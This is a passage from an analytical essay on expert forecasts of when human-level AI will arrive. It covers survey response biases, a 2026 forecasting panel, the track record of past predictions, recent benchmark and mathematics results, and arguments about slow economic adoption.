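Enthusiasts had less opportunity to select themselves than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers and none to another. It then offered everyone $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

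AI Impacts then compared the people who took part with those who did not. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and women at 66%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors gave about the same median as the other groups outside the AGI conferences, so having fewer of them probably made little difference to the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did. The HLMI date would have been slightly earlier if they had responded as often as everyone else.

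In October 2025 Grace replied to her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some had complained that respondents skipped many questions. She wrote that the survey shows most questions to only a random fraction of people, and that on average 96% of those who see a question answer it. Critics had also called the 15% response rate low. She replied that an analysis of 199 surveys had found a median of 26%, but that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%.

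She accepted that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to answer, but argued that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. As her main check, she looked only at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. That check concerns risk rather than dates, but the 10.3% figure also limits how far such people could have moved the dates. Even if all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year from 50% to (50 − 10.3) / 89.7, or about 44%.

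A similar calculation can estimate the effect of sceptics declining to take part. Grace knew of a few people who had declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, though she thought this unlikely. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047 and the other non-respondents thought as the respondents did, the average would be about 46%. A bias of this size would move the date by some years. Only a far larger bias, of a kind that none of these checks found, would change the answer from decades to centuries.

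The framing effect is much larger than any of these distortions. Grace herself regards the forecasts as "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### A panel in 2026

The most recent forecast dates come from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

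This is closer to the ordinary idea of human-level AI than either of Grace's milestones, because it doesn't require robots that can perform surgery. The standard is still high, since the machine has to outperform most professionals, not just match a typical one.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then assumed that this would happen and estimated the year. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

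Because these years assume that the event happens this century, 2050 is not a 50% year in the sense of the other surveys. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the chance that it happens at all before 2100 by the chance that it has happened by that year if so. For the experts:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance (× 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
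| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057, about seven years later than the headline date.

This is only approximate, because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. For example, three panelists might give AGI this century a 50%, 80% and 90% chance, and put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the panelists' overall chances are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. The real panel's median depends on which pairs of answers came from the same panelist.

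The panel's first round, in 2025, led to a dispute over wording. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement, reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who answers 23% may be sure that this share of the panel will choose "rapid", or may only think it the most likely share. The institute corrected its report to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

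Critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee, and that panelists had no slower option. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" also covered any slower future. Neither complaint applies directly to the 2026 dates, because respondents to that question gave a probability instead of choosing a scenario. The question still depends on a future panel's agreement, which might come some time after the AI itself.

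### What each wording supports

Answers to the HLMI question in 2023 put the chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century at about even, and the 2026 panel put it at roughly 40%. The strong conclusion, that human-level AI is likely by then, is a reasonable opinion on those figures, but the surveyed experts as a group did not hold it with any confidence. For the HLMI respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, the chance reached 50% in 2057, and answers to the FAOL question contradict the strong conclusion.

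The weak conclusion, that nobody can be confident that human-level AI is centuries away, holds even for the FAOL question. Of the people asked to name a year, at least 15% said FAOL would not reach even odds for two centuries or more. When Adamczewski reproduced the original method of averaging, the chance of FAOL did not reach 80% until 2843. These results give a sceptic good grounds for saying that full automation may be centuries away. But a sceptic who relies on Adamczewski's curve must also accept a 20% chance of full automation by 2051, about three decades after the survey.

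## How well expert forecasts about AI have done

The survey reply's last premise is that experts' dates are evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. The first argument against it is that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. A researcher who changes a translation program learns within days whether the change worked, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was right. The date also depends on matters few researchers study, such as how much investors will spend.

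In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third named a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", and long after 1985 people were still predicting human-level AI in about twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like amateurs', which would mean that expertise added nothing to the forecasts.

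AI Impacts rechecked the data in 2016 and found that the comparison with amateurs was based on a mistake. The dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors into groups, futurists and researchers aiming directly at general intelligence gave the earliest dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and everyone else gave the latest. This doesn't show that the experts knew more, because people who expect early success are more likely to go into the field.

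Simon's forecast is famous partly because it failed, so it may not be typical of its time. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Very few expected it within ten years. The rest split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Those who said twenty were badly wrong, and those who said fifty were also too early. But about a third said more than fifty years, which could still prove right, so the specialists of 1972 were much more cautious than Simon.

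A recent objection is that nobody should ask researchers for dates. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and deliberately did not ask for forecasts. They argue that surveys like Grace's treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. The criticism about hidden disagreement applies more to the headlines than to the surveys, since Grace asks each person for probabilities and Adamczewski could recover the spread from her data.

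In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. This question has a different weakness, because someone who expects AGI in the year 2500 could also agree.

### Forecasts that have come due

In the 2016 survey, Grace also asked about 32 milestones narrower than HLMI, and some of the forecasts can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to translate about as well as an amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and it did both by those dates. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, but Grace still listed this as a future task in 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118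 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90.

Alexander (2023), in *Through a glass darkly*, judged that the experts in Grace's 2016 survey had done well, and remarked that only they had seen the AI revolution coming. But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, Alexander found that respondents often gave future dates for things AI had already done. Errors about the present are more serious than wrong forecasts about 2050, and they suggest that luck played some part in the earlier success.

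A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 gives a cleaner test, because participants put probabilities on outcomes at fixed dates. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters, who have a proven talent for forecasting in general, gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the experts were less wrong, so their expertise may have helped.

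Forecasters did much better in a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. They predicted, about a year ahead, the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
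| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were well below the actual results, and one was too high. The forecasters had some help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record to 24% by the time the organisers updated the reference scores. They were also an unusual group, since most had little experience in AI and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

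Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the next year's benchmarks about equally well. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose date for HLMI is more likely to be right. Someone can predict every score correctly and still be decades out on that date, because it also depends on what the scores imply about progress towards HLMI.

Forecasts over a slightly longer period had larger errors and mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

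The panel's spring 2026 round went out of date almost as quickly. For one question, experts forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the length was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd writes that AI had already reached three hours that April.

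He says superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, also overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

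Todd's ranking comes from a period when progress sped up, so forecasters who expected fast progress look accurate whether or not their reasoning was good. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

### A problem forecast for 2054

The largest recorded forecasting error is in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey forecast that AI would need 27 years, until about 2050, for the task that VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives as "Solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". Todd reports a median forecast of about 2054 from the December 2024 survey.

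In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and members of the Lean community confirmed that it passes this check.

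This almost certainly counts under the wording of the survey item. The Riemann hypothesis is on the item's list of examples, and "such as" means that a comparable problem would also have been enough. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so the milestone may have come some months before the proof. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the item's use of the plural "problems" doesn't rule this out.

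Other forecasters also predicted dates that were too late, though they were answering different questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first full account of its panel, covers any case in which AI helps substantially. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result, so the Riemann proof may not settle it.

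| Forecaster | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 | Solving problems such as a Millennium problem | About 2050 |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Solving an unsolved problem like a Millennium problem | About 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one independently, with journal publication | December 2035 |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 | AI solves one or helps substantially | 60% chance by 2040 |
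| Terence Tao, about a month before the proof | People and AI together prove the Riemann hypothesis | About 2050 |

Tao has won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and follows AI closely. DeepTech reports his estimate.

A forecast that gives a 50% chance by a certain year allows for earlier dates, so one early result doesn't by itself prove the forecasters wrong. Suppose a respondent in December 2024 thought the chance was the same every year and reached 50% after 29 years. The yearly chance would be 1 − 0.5^(1/29), or about 2.4%, which gives a little under 5% over the first two years. Someone who expected AI to improve with time would have given those years even less. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but the Olympiad, Putnam and FrontierMath results all came early.

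### What the slow errors show

A forecast of 2054 can prove too late in any year before then, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. The recent long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore all be ones that were too late, even if the forecasters had no bias. This makes the Riemann case weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem, so the 2022 tournament and the panel's forecasts for the end of 2025 deserve more weight. Those forecasts also tended to underestimate progress, but by less.

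The direction of the errors also depends on the task. Researchers' forecasts were far too late for mathematics and somewhat too early for laundry. A machine can practise mathematics and programming millions of times with each answer checked automatically, which is much harder to do with laundry. If human-level AI is defined as covering only mental work, the record is a reason to move experts' dates earlier. Grace's definitions include every physical task, so it is much less clear which way to correct the dates given for them.

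These errors count against "centuries away" because they show that people can be confident an ability is distant and be badly wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to start worrying was when AI solved Millennium problems. They chose that test because it seemed so remote. A sceptic can reply that they chose badly, since mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than most jobs. That may be right, but then the sceptic's own sense of which abilities are remote is also unreliable.

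The same errors make the surveys poor evidence for any particular year, including 2040. In 2023 respondents expected machines to beat people at every task in 2047, three years before they expected machines to solve something like a Millennium problem. That order is hard to defend, since proving theorems is part of a mathematician's job. Between 2023 and 2024, the 2047 forecast also moved about four years further off. Replacing 2040 with an earlier year because experts' recent forecasts have been too late would only add a guess about their bias to their guess about the date.

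### What AI can do now

In 2016 both sides had to argue from forecasts because they had little else to go on. Direct measurements are now available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives tasks to both models and skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. A model's "time horizon" is how long these professionals take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

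The longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. These were mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is still much less reliable than a good colleague.

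The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI on real freelance projects. It measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still falls short on most projects, and the index leaves out all work that must be done in person. A benchmark score also doesn't show how much of the whole distance to human ability AI has covered. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the steady 5 to 10% every twenty years in Hanson's calculation.

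### Whole jobs and slow adoption

The sceptic's best current reply is that such results don't cover whole occupations. A job also includes deciding what is worth doing and noticing when a plan has gone wrong, which are harder to score than whether a program runs. METR's own update supports this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

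Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that AI has not yet reached human level across most mental work, but it gives no reason to think that getting there will take centuries. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

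Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is better known for an argument about adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes inventing a method from making useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. In slides for a World Bank conference, he compares AI with electricity, which changed factories only after their owners reorganised the work. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

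Recent data on AI use at work are consistent with this. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and found adoption "widespread but shallow": people use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do.

This argument concerns how people use AI, not what it can do. Grace told her respondents to ignore adoption, and a machine that could do every job would be human-level AI even if no employer bought it. Even if Narayanan is right about the economy, that doesn't support the claim that human-level AI is centuries away, and he doesn't say it does. He says he is not an AI sceptic and compares the technology's importance to that of the industrial revolution.

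One part of his argument does concern what AI will be able to do. He argues in the slides that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption would also slow AI's improvement. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. If he is right, AI might master jobs that depend on workplace experience much later than mathematics, where a computer can check the work.
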